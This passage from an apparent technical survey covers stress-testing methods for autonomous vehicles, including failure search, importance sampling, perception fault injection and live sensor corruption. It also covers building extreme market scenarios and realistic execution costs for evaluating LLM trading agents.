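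| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | No collisions | No collisions |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing caused collisions with little compute, but the collisions were nearly all alike and required errors that were much less probable than those in the collisions found by diffusion sampling. It therefore did not find the most likely failure, which is what it is meant to find. Warner and colleagues found that it had learned to push the perceived position to the right for a while and then to the left, although only the push to the left was needed for the collision.

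Diffusion sampling found nine collisions. Five were planner failures, but avoiding the other four would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of. Testers need to separate these two groups before they send a list of failures to the engineers.

The team also looked for patterns in 300 failures from adaptive stress testing and reduced them to three typical error sequences. These reproduced collisions in every scenario tested, so engineers can study three cases instead of 300. In a separate check, moving the cut-in point 5 meters closer or farther away still caused a collision in all 100 runs at each distance.

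Testers who save time by searching only the hardest scenarios can miss failures in easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined eight autopilots and found that passing a difficult test did not guarantee passing an easier one.

### Estimating how often failures happen

The algorithm chose the errors to cause crashes, so the 94.6% collision rate is not an estimate of how often the truck would crash in real cut-ins. Testers can estimate the true rate with importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more common in the simulator and then corrects the result for their increased frequency.

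Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a sequence of events *x* in real traffic, and *q*(*x*) its probability in the biased simulator. Each run receives the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and the estimated failure rate over *n* runs is

*P* = (1/*n*) Σ *F*(*xᵢ*) *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

where *F* is 1 for a run that ends in failure and 0 for any other.

Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in a tenth of those cases. The true rate is one collision in 100,000 trips. A tester makes the pedestrian appear in half of the simulated trips, so each trip with a pedestrian has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 1,000 runs produce 50 collisions, the raw rate is 5%, but the weighted rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which is one in 100,000. Random simulation would need about 5 million runs to estimate the rate as precisely.

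The correction works only if the biased simulator can produce every kind of failure that occurs in real traffic. If the car also hits cyclists but the simulator never generates those collisions, weighting can't add them, and the estimate will be too low. A search that keeps finding the same failure can similarly miss others. In NASA slides titled *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn that accelerating the simulation can make the resulting probabilities misleading.

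*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses importance sampling to estimate crash rates in simulated traffic. At each moment, the software rates the possible maneuvers of nearby vehicles by how often drivers make them and how likely they are to cause a crash, then makes the most critical vehicle more likely to attempt a dangerous one. It predicts which maneuvers are dangerous using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. If the model matched the car poorly, the search would be less efficient, but the importance-sampling weights would still correct the crash rate as long as the simulation sometimes included the maneuvers that were dangerous for the car.

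A fixed list of scenarios cannot give a crash rate in this way. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the traffic simulator used in that work, notes that such lists do not reflect how often each situation arises on real roads.

### Injecting faults into the perception output

Simulating individual raindrops and laser pulses is slow. Testers can instead change the list of objects that perception passes to the planner, by deleting, adding or moving a car. This skips the sensors and the detection software, so the same test can run on systems with different sensors.

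*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2026; first posted in 2025) reports 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, where five other cars had the right of way. The team injected faults into 9,661 runs and left the other 8,695 as a baseline, of which about 1% ended in a collision. The table shows how each fault changed the odds of a collision, which for rare events is close to the change in probability.

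| Fault | Change to the perception output | Collision odds compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Missed car | Removes one car | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | Removes all cars in a sector 40° to 60° wide | 4.9 times |
| Rotation | Turns cars' positions by 5° to 25° | 2.5 times |
| Phantom car | Adds a car that is not there | 2.2 times |
| Delay | Makes the data 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.8 times |
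| Distance error | Scales each car's distance from the junction | 1.5 times, not statistically significant |

The effects varied widely around these averages. A 25° rotation to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while rotations to the left had no significant effect. A 0.58-second delay tripled the odds, but a 0.29-second delay did not change them significantly. When the missing or phantom car was third in line, the odds fell to about a quarter of the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout and traffic of this one junction, so the ranking may differ at other junctions.

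The study also reports that the faults reduced the car's average distance to other vehicles by 1.6 meters, from a baseline of 8.62 meters. The faults cannot explain all of this reduction. In the runs with "permanent" faults, the software determined at random, once at the start, whether the fault would occur, with a probability between 1% and 50%. Averaged over the five probabilities used, the fault was present in only about 18% of these runs, yet the average distance over all of them fell by 1.73 meters. For the faults alone to cause that drop, they would have had to cut the distance by about 9.5 meters in the runs where they occurred, which is more than the baseline distance.

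The baseline runs must therefore have differed from the others in some further way. Comparisons among the fault runs are more reliable, and in those the odds of a collision were still about 13 times as high when the fault probability was 50% as when it was 1%.

The injected errors should also resemble those of real perception systems. In *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021) run simulated sensors many times, record the errors in the perceived positions, and fit a probability model to them. The search can then use that model without simulating the sensors again.

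Testers can also inject values that no working sensor would produce. *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, from NREC, a robotics center at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a tool that sends abnormal inputs, such as out-of-range readings, until the system behaves unsafely. These inputs can expose ordinary software bugs, such as a division by zero, that realistic perception errors might never trigger.

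### Generated driving worlds

Artists and engineers traditionally build simulated streets by hand, which limits how many unusual scenes they can include. A learned world model generates the scenes instead. Developers train it on driving recordings to predict what the sensors will record next, given the car's actions. The driving system can then steer through the generated scene in a closed loop.

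The British self-driving company Wayve published GAIA-2 in March 2025. It generates matching video for several cameras and lets testers specify the weather, the road layout and the positions of other vehicles. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025, with more emphasis on safety testing. It can replay a recorded drive with the car on a different path, for example one that leads to a near miss. In 2025, Nvidia released its Cosmos world models for other developers to adapt.

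In February 2026 Waymo introduced a world model based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's generator of interactive worlds. Waymo's model produces LiDAR data as well as camera images. Its examples included a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant on the road, which few fleets will ever record often enough to test on.

Generating a scene doesn't show how likely it is. A tester can ask for an elephant and see whether the car stops, but needs a separate estimate of how often elephants appear before using the result in a crash rate. The scene may also contain errors that people don't notice but that affect the driving software, as with Mohamed and Huang's synthetic fog. The risk of such errors is greatest in the rarest scenes, because the world model had few similar examples to learn from.

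Other road users have to behave realistically too. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) notes that simulators often leave out the emergency response, in which a driver sees the danger and brakes or swerves. Without it, the simulated driver rams the car under test. The paper's system, CrashSim, retrieves real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

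### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A simple simulator may update the scene only twice a second or leave out the software that smooths noisy measurements. The simulated car may then crash because of that simplification, and engineers could waste weeks on a fault that the real car does not have.

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for failures in a low-fidelity simulator, then check each one in a high-fidelity simulator. Replaying the same disturbances may not work, because small differences between the simulators build up over the run. Their algorithm starts the high-fidelity simulator a few moments before the collision and searches for disturbances that still cause it. It then moves the starting point back and repeats the search until it reaches the beginning of the run. If it moves back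 five times in a row without finding a failure, it rejects the original failure as an artifact of the low-fidelity simulator.

In one test, the low-fidelity simulator rounded every position and speed to one decimal place. Guided by a failure found in that simulator, the algorithm needed 2,840 steps in the detailed simulator to find a collision, compared with 46,800 without that guidance. It had already used 57,200 low-fidelity steps, so the method saves time only if those steps run much faster than detailed ones. The check can also reject a real failure if the algorithm cannot reproduce it within its limits.

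### Failures the simulator cannot show

Failures that a search misses are harder to notice because they leave nothing to investigate. Warner and colleagues changed only the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, so their search could not show what the truck would do if its perception system did not detect that vehicle. A simulator that models a flooded lane as dry road could not have reproduced Waymo's San Antonio incident.

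Testers can check a simulator by recreating known incidents with the software version in use at the time. If the real car failed but the simulated car drives through safely every time, the simulator is probably missing something that mattered. Testers can also run the perception software on a real recording and a simulated copy of the same scene, and compare the objects it misses in each.

To check crash rates, testers need to compare simulated traffic as a whole with real traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adjusts how often simulated drivers make each type of mistake until the mix of crashes matches real statistics. The calculation assumes that crashes rise in proportion to the mistakes that cause them. This holds only for small changes, so the software adjusts the rates a little at a time, rerunning the simulation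 each time. Matching these statistics is not evidence of realism, because the simulator was tuned to match them, so testers should also check it against crash data from other places or years.

Even a well-tuned simulator may not accurately reproduce how the car's brakes, tires and computers respond. Warner and colleagues did not examine whether their simulated collisions would happen on a real road. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a way to narrow the gap between simulation and real driving, in which a physical car drives on a test track among real and virtual vehicles. Collisions with the virtual vehicles cause no damage. If the car performs well, the software makes the vehicles around it more aggressive.

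## Injecting faults into a moving vehicle

The last stage of testing uses a real car. Testers can't schedule fog or a camera failure, so they simulate these conditions with software that sits between the sensors and the driving system and corrupts the data while the car moves.

### Three levels of test

In their July 2026 study, Lambertenghi and colleagues applied the same set of corruptions at three levels of realism.

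| Level | What the tester does | What it adds | Costs and risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Corrupts a recording and compares the system's outputs with those for the original | An exactly repeatable comparison of many corruptions | Cheap and safe, but errors have no consequences |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Replays the recording through the car's own computers and corrupts it on the way | Real processing times and delays | Ties up the car's hardware, and replayed data still do not react to the system |
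| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Corrupts live sensor data while the system drives | Real steering, brakes and road, with each error changing what the sensors record next | Slow, impossible to repeat exactly, and able to cause a real crash |

Hardware tests matter because late data can be as harmful as wrong data. At 20 km/h, a car travels 1.1 meters in 200 milliseconds. *From Code to Road* (2026) describes a test bench that links a real vehicle to a virtual copy of it. The delay on the link grew once the car-following program started, because the program took up computing power. A component that is fast enough by itself can therefore be late when the whole system is running.

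Testers can also create faults inside the computers at the hardware level. The test rig in *FaultGene* (2026) delays sensor data, shifts the recorded position of a sensor, and flips individual bits in the processors. Because this rig runs in a closed loop, a flipped bit can affect the rest of the drive.

### The street experiment

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested 72 corruptions, 41 for cameras at five severity levels and 31 for LiDAR at three. The Passat drove at 20 km/h on a 450-meter public street with three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars that stuck out into its lane. The team tested both the modular LiDAR system and the camera network that outputs steering commands. They had trained the camera network on 150 earlier drives along the same street.

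The recording contained 30 images and five point clouds per second. A live corruption therefore had to finish within 33 ms for an image or 200 ms for a point cloud, or the data would pile up. Five camera corruptions were too slow: fog, zoom blur, phase scrambling, Poisson noise and rain. Fog and zoom blur took about 290 ms each. Eleven LiDAR corruptions were also too slow, including every detailed model of snow, rain and fog.

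That left 56 corruptions for the road tests. The car never drove with synthetic fog or falling rain in its camera images, although both are obvious things to test. For LiDAR, the team wrote simplified weather effects that ran in less than 2 ms but were not equivalent to the detailed models. On recorded data, the system kept 77% of its normal detections under the simplified fog, compared with 88% and 95% under the two detailed fog models. It kept 89% under the simplified snow, compared with 35%, 43% and 96% under the three detailed snow models. The result of a snow test therefore depends heavily on which snow model the tester can run fast enough.

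The team made 119 live runs, starting each corruption at its highest severity and testing a lower level only after a failure. Fifteen of the 36 camera corruptions and 16 of the 20 LiDAR corruptions caused a failure at one or more levels. Six of the LiDAR corruptions caused failures even at the mildest level.

### How well the recordings predicted the driving

For the camera network, the rank correlation between steering error on recorded images and failure rate on the street was 0.56. Lambertenghi and colleagues also listed the five worst combinations of corruption and severity level at each stage, and no combination appeared on both lists. For the LiDAR system, the correlation between lost detections and failure rate was 0.40, and two of the five worst combinations appeared on both lists. Errors in the positions of detected objects did not correlate significantly with failures.

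The table shows some of the mismatches. The offline figures are for the level with the worst result. The camera figure is the typical error in steering wheel angle, calculated from the published mean squared error. The LiDAR figure is the share of normal detections that remained.

| Corruption | Worst offline result | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: raindrops | 79° error | Finished at the highest level |
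| Camera: evened-out brightness | 65° error | Finished at the highest level, with very jerky steering |
| Camera: glass blur | 41° error | Oversteered at levels 3, 4 and 5 |
| Camera: high-pass filter | 18° error | Collided at level 5, after 96% of the route |
| LiDAR: random thinning, first version | 65% kept | Finished at the highest level |
| LiDAR: random thinning, second version | 94% kept | Collided at levels 2 and 3 |
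| LiDAR: uniform noise | 90% kept | Failed at the highest level, after 10% of the route |
| LiDAR: uniform noise on vehicles only | 95% kept | Collided at all three levels |

Uniform noise, which moves every LiDAR point by a small random amount, ended a run on the street less than 45 meters from the start, even though it preserved 94% of detections on average across its three levels. An engineer who saw only the detection figure would probably have given it low priority.

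The lack of overlap between the camera lists is less serious than it sounds, because the team drove most cases only once. Nearly every case therefore has a failure rate of either 0% or 100%. Dozens of camera cases tie for worst, so the choice of the top five is largely arbitrary.

The team drove with 36 camera corruptions. The six with the highest average offline error all caused failures, but so did nine of the other 30. Testing on recordings was good at identifying the most damaging corruptions, but a tester who tried only those six on the street would have missed the other nine.

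### How small errors grow

The steering network sends commands to the wheels, and nothing else in the system checks them. If an error leaves the car pointing 2° off course for five seconds at 20 km/h, the car ends up about a meter to one side. On this street, it could hit a parked car. The camera's unusual view from there also makes the next error more likely.

Some failures built up slowly. When the corruption blanked out parts of the image, the car strayed an average of 0.75 meters from its normal path in the run it finished, and 0.91 meters before it failed at higher corruption levels. With the high-pass filter, the average deviation was about the same in the run that failed as in the one that succeeded, so it gave no warning of the failure.

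The LiDAR system failed differently because parked cars briefly disappeared from its detections. These gaps barely affected the average, and in the runs that finished, the system still detected at least 94% of the vehicles within 5 meters. But a car at 20 km/h covers 5 meters in 0.9 seconds, during which the LiDAR delivers only four or five scans. If two scans in a row miss a parked car, the planner may steer back toward it, with about half the distance left to correct course. Lambertenghi and colleagues think even such brief gaps can cause a collision. They add that repeated flickering in the detections can keep the planner from settling on a path, which may have contributed to the runs in which the car understeered or left the road.

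A detection rate of 94% can therefore describe a system that misses a single scan every few seconds, which the planner can ignore, or one that detects everything on the open road but stops detecting the parked car just as the vehicle reaches it. Testers working with recordings can tell the two apart by measuring the longest run of consecutive misses for each nearby object, as well as the average detection rate.

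Where an error happens also matters. The failures clustered at a few places on the street, including the middle section for the camera network and an early stretch for the LiDAR system. The same wrong command would do less harm on an empty straight. With the high-pass filter, the car would have passed if the route had been 5% shorter.

### Retraining on corrupted images

The team then made one altered copy of each training image, choosing the corruption and its level at random, and trained the camera network further on the originals and copies. This time without corruption software, they drove the vehicle with the original and retrained networks three times each in normal conditions and in four kinds of real adverse conditions.

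| Real condition | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 finished | 3 of 3 finished |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windshield | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The retrained network finished all 12 runs in adverse conditions, and the original finished one. In two of the glare runs, the original failed after less than 15% of the route. In normal driving, which retraining sometimes makes worse, the average deviation from the normal path fell from 1.18 to 1.02 meters.

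This is stronger evidence than a better score on the same synthetic corruptions would be, because real mud and glare differ from the software's versions. The difference between the networks is also far too large to be luck. The result is weaker evidence of how safe the retrained network is, because 12 successes in 12 independent runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%. The experiment also lacked a third network with the same amount of extra training on clean images, so some of the improvement may have come from training for longer.

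The raindrop results raise doubts about whether synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones. The original network finished the route with synthetic raindrops at the highest level, but did not reach the end of the street in any of its three runs with real ones. The comparison is rough because the real-weather runs used a longer route and the synthetic test was a single run. Even so, a tester who relied on the synthetic raindrops would have wrongly cleared the network to drive with real ones.

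### What one car on one street can establish

The team trained the small camera network, based on a 2016 design, on the same street where they tested it. Large modern driving models may be steadier, or may fail in other ways. At 20 km/h, the car also had more time to recover than it would at normal city speeds. Neither system combined cameras with LiDAR, so the experiment cannot show whether one sensor would have made up for the other. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a method for injecting camera and LiDAR faults into systems that do combine them.

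Starting at the highest level may also have hidden some failures. For three camera corruptions (edge outlines, zigzag lines and lightning), the offline error was larger at some milder level than at level 5. The car passed all three at level 5, so nobody drove the milder versions. The smoke results support the procedure, because the car finished at level 4, where the offline error peaked, but failed at level 5. A simple safeguard would be to drive each corruption both at its highest level and at the level with the largest offline error.

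Relying on single runs is the larger weakness. If a corruption makes a system fail half the time, one run will miss the problem half the time, while three runs will miss it one time in eight. Chance could also explain part of the odd contrast between the two versions of random thinning. Repeated drives with clean data would show how often the LiDAR system fails on that street anyway.

### Other tests with real vehicles

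An earlier experiment with a small car shows how much results can vary between identical runs. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a camera-equipped model car around an indoor track with obstacles. They compared real runs with a simulation and two hybrids. In the first hybrid, called vehicle-in-the-loop, the real car moved but received only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, software added virtual objects to real sensor data. The table gives the number of failed runs when no corruptions were applied.

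| System and setting | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles near a turn | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles near a turn | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulation produced failures that did not happen in reality and missed ones that did. The simulated car also traveled 30% farther than the real one on the same throttle commands. Using a real car removed nearly all of that error, but the failures matched only when the sensor data were real as well. When the team gave the modular system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car finished all eight runs, so the failures had come from perception.

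These results support corrupting live data on a real car rather than building the whole scene in software, though they concern virtual obstacles, not virtual weather. The modular system also failed four times in eight clean runs, which shows why one run per condition is too few.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) looked for an offline score that better predicts driving performance in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*. They compared 82 variants of one driving model in a simulator, without corruptions. The best existing offline score correlated at about 0.61 with driving performance. Their score gives more weight to errors on images where the model is unsure. They measured this uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and checking how much its answer changed. This raised the correlation to 0.69, and measuring uncertainty with several separately trained models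 raised it to 0.80. On a remote-controlled car in a pedestrian plaza, the new score was the best predictor of finishing the route, but a plain average error better predicted the overall driving score.

The plain average did well there, but it can mislead badly. *Lao Siji* (2026) trains a driving model in scenes rebuilt from recorded drives. One variant, trained for longer on human driving, had the lowest open-loop path error in its group but added the most failures for which the car was at fault. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. Its offline test converts a series of steering and pedal commands into the path the car would take, then measures the error in that path. This path error predicted success in a simulator better than the error in each separate command did, as one would expect if small errors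 accumulate.

Wang and colleagues found the strongest correlation so far, 0.90, between an offline safety score and performance in simulated driving. They compared eight quite different models, and distinguishing a good model from a poor one is easier than predicting which of 36 corruptions will make a single model crash. Even among those eight, the model ranked third offline came fifth in driving.

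Some road data also point to better transfer. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events from real drives by an end-to-end system and replayed each in a simulator, with two seconds of recorded data followed by eight seconds of closed-loop driving. Measures such as distance from the lane center correlated highly between the simulator and the road. But the events were ordinary intersections, curves and stops with clean sensor data, and eight seconds gives errors little time to build up.

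Testers can also make an offline perception test more useful by setting a deadline for each detection. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision models recognize a stop sign before the car reaches its stopping distance. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction time, that distance is about 26 meters on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. A model that recognizes the sign at 40 meters therefore passes on dry asphalt but fails on wet, even if its accuracy is the same. In simulation, fog and low sun impaired the models most. Results on recordings from a test vehicle were broadly similar, though the models did not control the vehicle.

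### Test tracks and trucks

A closed track removes the danger to other road users. The self-driving truck company Waabi alters camera and LiDAR data on a moving truck within a few milliseconds, so that the truck reacts to virtual pedestrians or drunk drivers on an empty track. Urtasun (2025) reports in *The ultimate driving test for AI* that Waabi had used the method for more than two years, but gives no failure figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often Waabi's simulations had predicted the truck's behavior.

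Track operators can also create weather physically. *ROADVIEW*, a page from the EU agency CINEA, describes an automated vehicle driving through artificial heavy rain on a track in southern Germany. Real water affects every sensor at once and wets the road, which corruption software can't do. The same project also has a laboratory system that combines real components with virtual extreme weather, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Testing Automated Driving in Extreme Conditions* (2026).

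Aurora, another self-driving truck company, injects faults into its trucks on highways. After each fault, the truck has to respond correctly, such as by pulling over, and then an onboard operator takes control and merges back into traffic. Aurora runs dozens of these tests a day, according to its *Capability spotlight fault management*. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), a truck with a dirty sensor should first clean it, then slow down, and pull over if cleaning is not enough.

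These tests use a different criterion from the street experiment in Germany, where a run succeeded only if the car reached the end of the route. That rule would count a safe stop after detecting bad LiDAR data as a failure, the same as hitting a parked car, so a complete live test needs to score both the driving and the fallback.

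## Building extreme market scenarios

Software can add fog to a recorded street because physicists know how fog scatters light. Economists have no comparable formula for a market crash, so testers build extreme markets in one of four ways.

| Method | What the tester does | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Feeds the agent the prices and news of a past crisis | How the agent would have traded a real crash | There are few crises, and a language model may remember them |
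| Altered history | Enlarges returns, reorders blocks of days or inserts sudden gaps | How severe a crash has to be before the agent fails | The edits can break the links between prices, volume and news |
| Generated paths | Draws new price series from a statistical or neural model | How often the agent fails across thousands of different crashes | The model may not have learned what a crash looks like |
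| Reactive market | Lets the agent's orders move prices on a simulated exchange | Whether the agent's own trades deepen the fall | The simulated reaction may be wrong |

### Replay and altered history

A replay keeps prices, volume and news in their original order. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* replays 2020, when the SPY fund lost a third of its value in 23 trading days and then recovered, as well as the slow decline of 2022 and the rally of 2026. Its 56 stocks are today's large companies. Holding them in equal amounts would have earned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for SPY, because the list leaves out companies that have since shrunk. A market-crash test on such a list is too easy, so testers should use the list from the first day of the replay.

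The simplest alteration multiplies every return by a fixed number. At a factor of three, a 2% fall becomes a 6% fall. Varying the factor gives the tester severity levels like those for fog. Another method, bootstrapping, builds a new history by drawing pieces of the old one at random. If the pieces are single days, the new history loses the long turbulent spells of real markets, so testers usually draw blocks of several weeks, using the same dates for every stock. Bootstrapping alone cannot produce a day worse than the worst on record. To create one, the tester has to scale the returns or insert a gap, which is a large fall between one price and the next with no chance to trade.

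*Portfolio Optimization Proxies under Label Scarcity and Regime Shifts* (2026) makes three changes in a fixed order. It first moves each asset's return 70% of the way toward that day's average across all assets, so that the assets rise and fall together. It then adds three bursts of high volatility, and finally random jumps, 80% of them downward.

The first step alone doesn't make the market harsher. Suppose ten stocks are equally volatile and each pair has a correlation of 0.3. The blending raises the correlation to 0.85 but cuts each stock's volatility by 35%. An equally weighted portfolio of all ten earns exactly what it did before, because the average return has not changed. If the tester then scales each stock back to its original volatility, the portfolio's volatility rises by 53%.

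### From 10% to 60% volatility

A calm market with 10% annual volatility has a daily standard deviation of about 0.63%, and a stressed market with 60% annual volatility has one of about 3.8%. A 3.8% daily move is therefore six standard deviations in the calm market and one in the stressed market. If returns followed a bell curve, a move at least that large would happen about once in two million years in the calm market and on nearly a third of days in the stressed market. Testers should state the size of a shock in percent, since "a six-sigma day" could mean a move of 3.8% or 23%.

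The change is hardest on agents that set their position sizes from recent volatility. For example, a hypothetical agent targets a portfolio volatility of 10%, measures market volatility over the past 20 trading days, and cannot borrow. The table shows what happens when market volatility jumps to 60%, assuming the market moves exactly one standard deviation each day.

| Stressed days so far | Volatility the agent measures | Share it holds in stocks next |
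|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% |
| 1 | 17% | 60% |
| 3 | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | 31% | 32% |
| 10 | 43% | 23% |
| 20 | 60% | 17% |

On the first stressed day, the agent is still fully invested and takes six times its intended risk. If the market falls 3.8% on each of the first five days, for a total of 17.5%, the agent loses 10.3%. If the same 17.5% fall comes as a single overnight gap, the agent loses all 17.5% because it cannot sell on the way down. An agent that could borrow would hold twice its capital in stocks after a very quiet spell with 5% volatility, and would lose 35% in the same gap.

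A good set of scenarios should therefore include the same total fall at several speeds. It should also include a fast recovery, because the agent holds little stock until 20 calm days have passed after the crash.

### What has to change along with the price

A test that lowers prices and changes nothing else lets the agent leave a crash as easily as a quiet market. In a real crash, the spread, which is the gap between the best available buying and selling prices, usually widens. Large orders also move the price further. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, give the standard estimate, the square-root law:

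*I* = *σY*√(*Q*/*V*)

Here *I* is the expected price change, *σ* is the daily volatility, *Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the day's trading volume, and *Y* is about 0.5 in real markets. An order for 10% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.1% when annual volatility is 10%, and by 0.6% when it is 60%. If the volume the market can absorb also drops to a quarter of normal, the price change doubles to 1.2%.

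Testers should not simply use the recorded volume for *V*. If they used the volume from the 2010 Flash Crash, the formula would make selling look cheaper as the crash got worse.

Portfolio risk depends on correlations as well as volatility. For the ten stocks above, if each one's volatility rises from 10% to 60% and the correlations stay at 0.3, portfolio volatility rises from 6% to 36%. If the correlations also rise to 0.85, portfolio volatility reaches 56%. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) warns that shocking one type of asset alone can produce inconsistent scenarios, and proposes shocks that follow the historical links between markets.

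*Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (You, Kuehlkamp and Joshi, 2026) studies software that manages the reserves behind a digital currency. It argues that such software fails in a crisis partly because its designers estimated risk only from calm periods. The paper's simulator can introduce a 10% fall in the value of the reserves, a 50% fall in sentiment and a coordinated rush to redeem the currency.

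Delays and halts can also stop an agent from carrying out a sensible decision. US exchanges normally pause all stock trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds China's rules into its simulator. Agents cannot sell a stock that has fallen by its daily limit, which is 10% on the main boards, or shares they bought that day. An agent that plans to sell any stock that falls 8% may be able to sell only at a much lower price.

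### How free trading flatters an agent

Many backtests assume that every order goes through in full at the closing price. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, uses a more realistic formula:

Price paid = closing price × (1 + half the spread + *s* + *κq*/*V* + *λv*)

For a sale, the simulator subtracts the costs instead. *s* is a small fixed cost, *q* is the number of shares traded, *V* is the volume in that period, and *v* is the gap between the period's highest and lowest prices divided by the closing price. The constants *κ* and *λ* set how much the order's size and the price swings affect the costs. The simulator can also delay orders and cancel any part that exceeds a set fraction of the volume.

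Xue ranked five language models and seven simple trading rules by Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) on the same artificial prices, first with nearly ideal trading and then with realistic costs and delays. The two rankings largely agreed in calm markets, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), but the correlation was only 0.21 in volatile markets. Simple rules took the top five places under nearly ideal trading, but language models took four of the top five under realistic trading.

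These rankings came from two assets and 12 trading decisions, and the uncertainty ranges for the two correlations overlap. The correlation in volatile markets rose to 0.85 with ten assets, and stayed between 0.71 and 0.90 when Xue ran the simple rules on real prices. The 0.21 figure is therefore atypical and shows the risk of relying on small tests.

Another paper by Xue, *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), reports that the average return fell from 48.6% with ideal trading to 42.3% with realistic trading and 33.0% with longer delays. The share of orders filled fell from 97% to 88% and then to 72%.

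Even small costs can erase the profit of a strategy that trades often. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* had a language model score the tone of headlines, and the scores weakly predicted the next day's returns. But 82% of the top-ranked stocks changed each day, so a cost of 0.027% per trade would have erased the gain. Xu and colleagues point out that some studies charge only commission and leave out the spread, price impact, borrowing costs, failed orders and delays.

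The trading condition that matters most depends on the size of the account. In Xue's simulator, a $100,000 account never came near the volume limits, so spreads and delays mattered more. At $30 million, the volume limit cut between 33% and 95% of orders, depending on the test.

### Simulated markets that react

A formula for price impact charges the agent for its order, but the later prices in a replay do not respond to that order. *LOB-Bench* (2025) describes this as unrealistic. Some simulators fill the market with artificial traders. Others generate the next orders and cancellations with a neural network trained on messages to a real exchange, much as a language model learns from text.

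Nigmatulin and colleagues tested whether five such networks react realistically. They fed each one a series of 100 small buy or sell orders and measured how far the price moved. To isolate the network's reaction, they repeated each run with the orders executed but hidden from the network. A replay of recorded data showed no price impact, as expected. All five networks reacted on all five stocks tested, but too strongly. For the chipmaker AMD, the impact was 4 to 17 times its usual strength in real markets.

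The simulated price also failed to recover. In real markets, about a third of the impact disappears soon after a large order ends, and about half is gone after ten times the order's duration. In the simulations, four of the five networks kept moving AMD's price in the direction of the order after the last trade. An agent tested in such a market would appear to cause a lasting price drop whenever it sold, and training it there would teach it the wrong way to split up its orders.

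The networks whose data looked most realistic did not reliably have the most realistic reactions. The errors were largest for EA, a games company and the only stock outside the training data, where the impact was 24 to 100 times the usual strength. As with generated driving scenes, the errors may be worst in the rare conditions that a stress test is meant to cover.

### False news and bad prices

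A test that includes news needs exact publication times. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so an agent can trade at the 4:00 p.m. closing price on a headline published at 4:05 p.m. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* measured the effect with a simple rule that buys a stock after good company results or forecasts and bets against it after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% per trade with headlines matched by date, but lost 0.07% per trade with exact times and trades at the next opening price.

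To catch such errors, the benchmark replaces everything after a chosen day with random data and checks that the agent's earlier inputs stay the same. This caught all 48 errors the researchers planted, but only when the agent traded on the chosen days. When the dates were fixed in advance, the check missed every one-day error in the 2026 replays.

When testers insert a false headline, they also have to decide whether other traders in the scenario believe it. If the price does not move, the agent can tell that other traders ignored the story. If the price falls and later recovers, as Emulex's did, the initial fall seems to confirm the story. Running both versions shows how much the agent relies on the headline and how much on the price.

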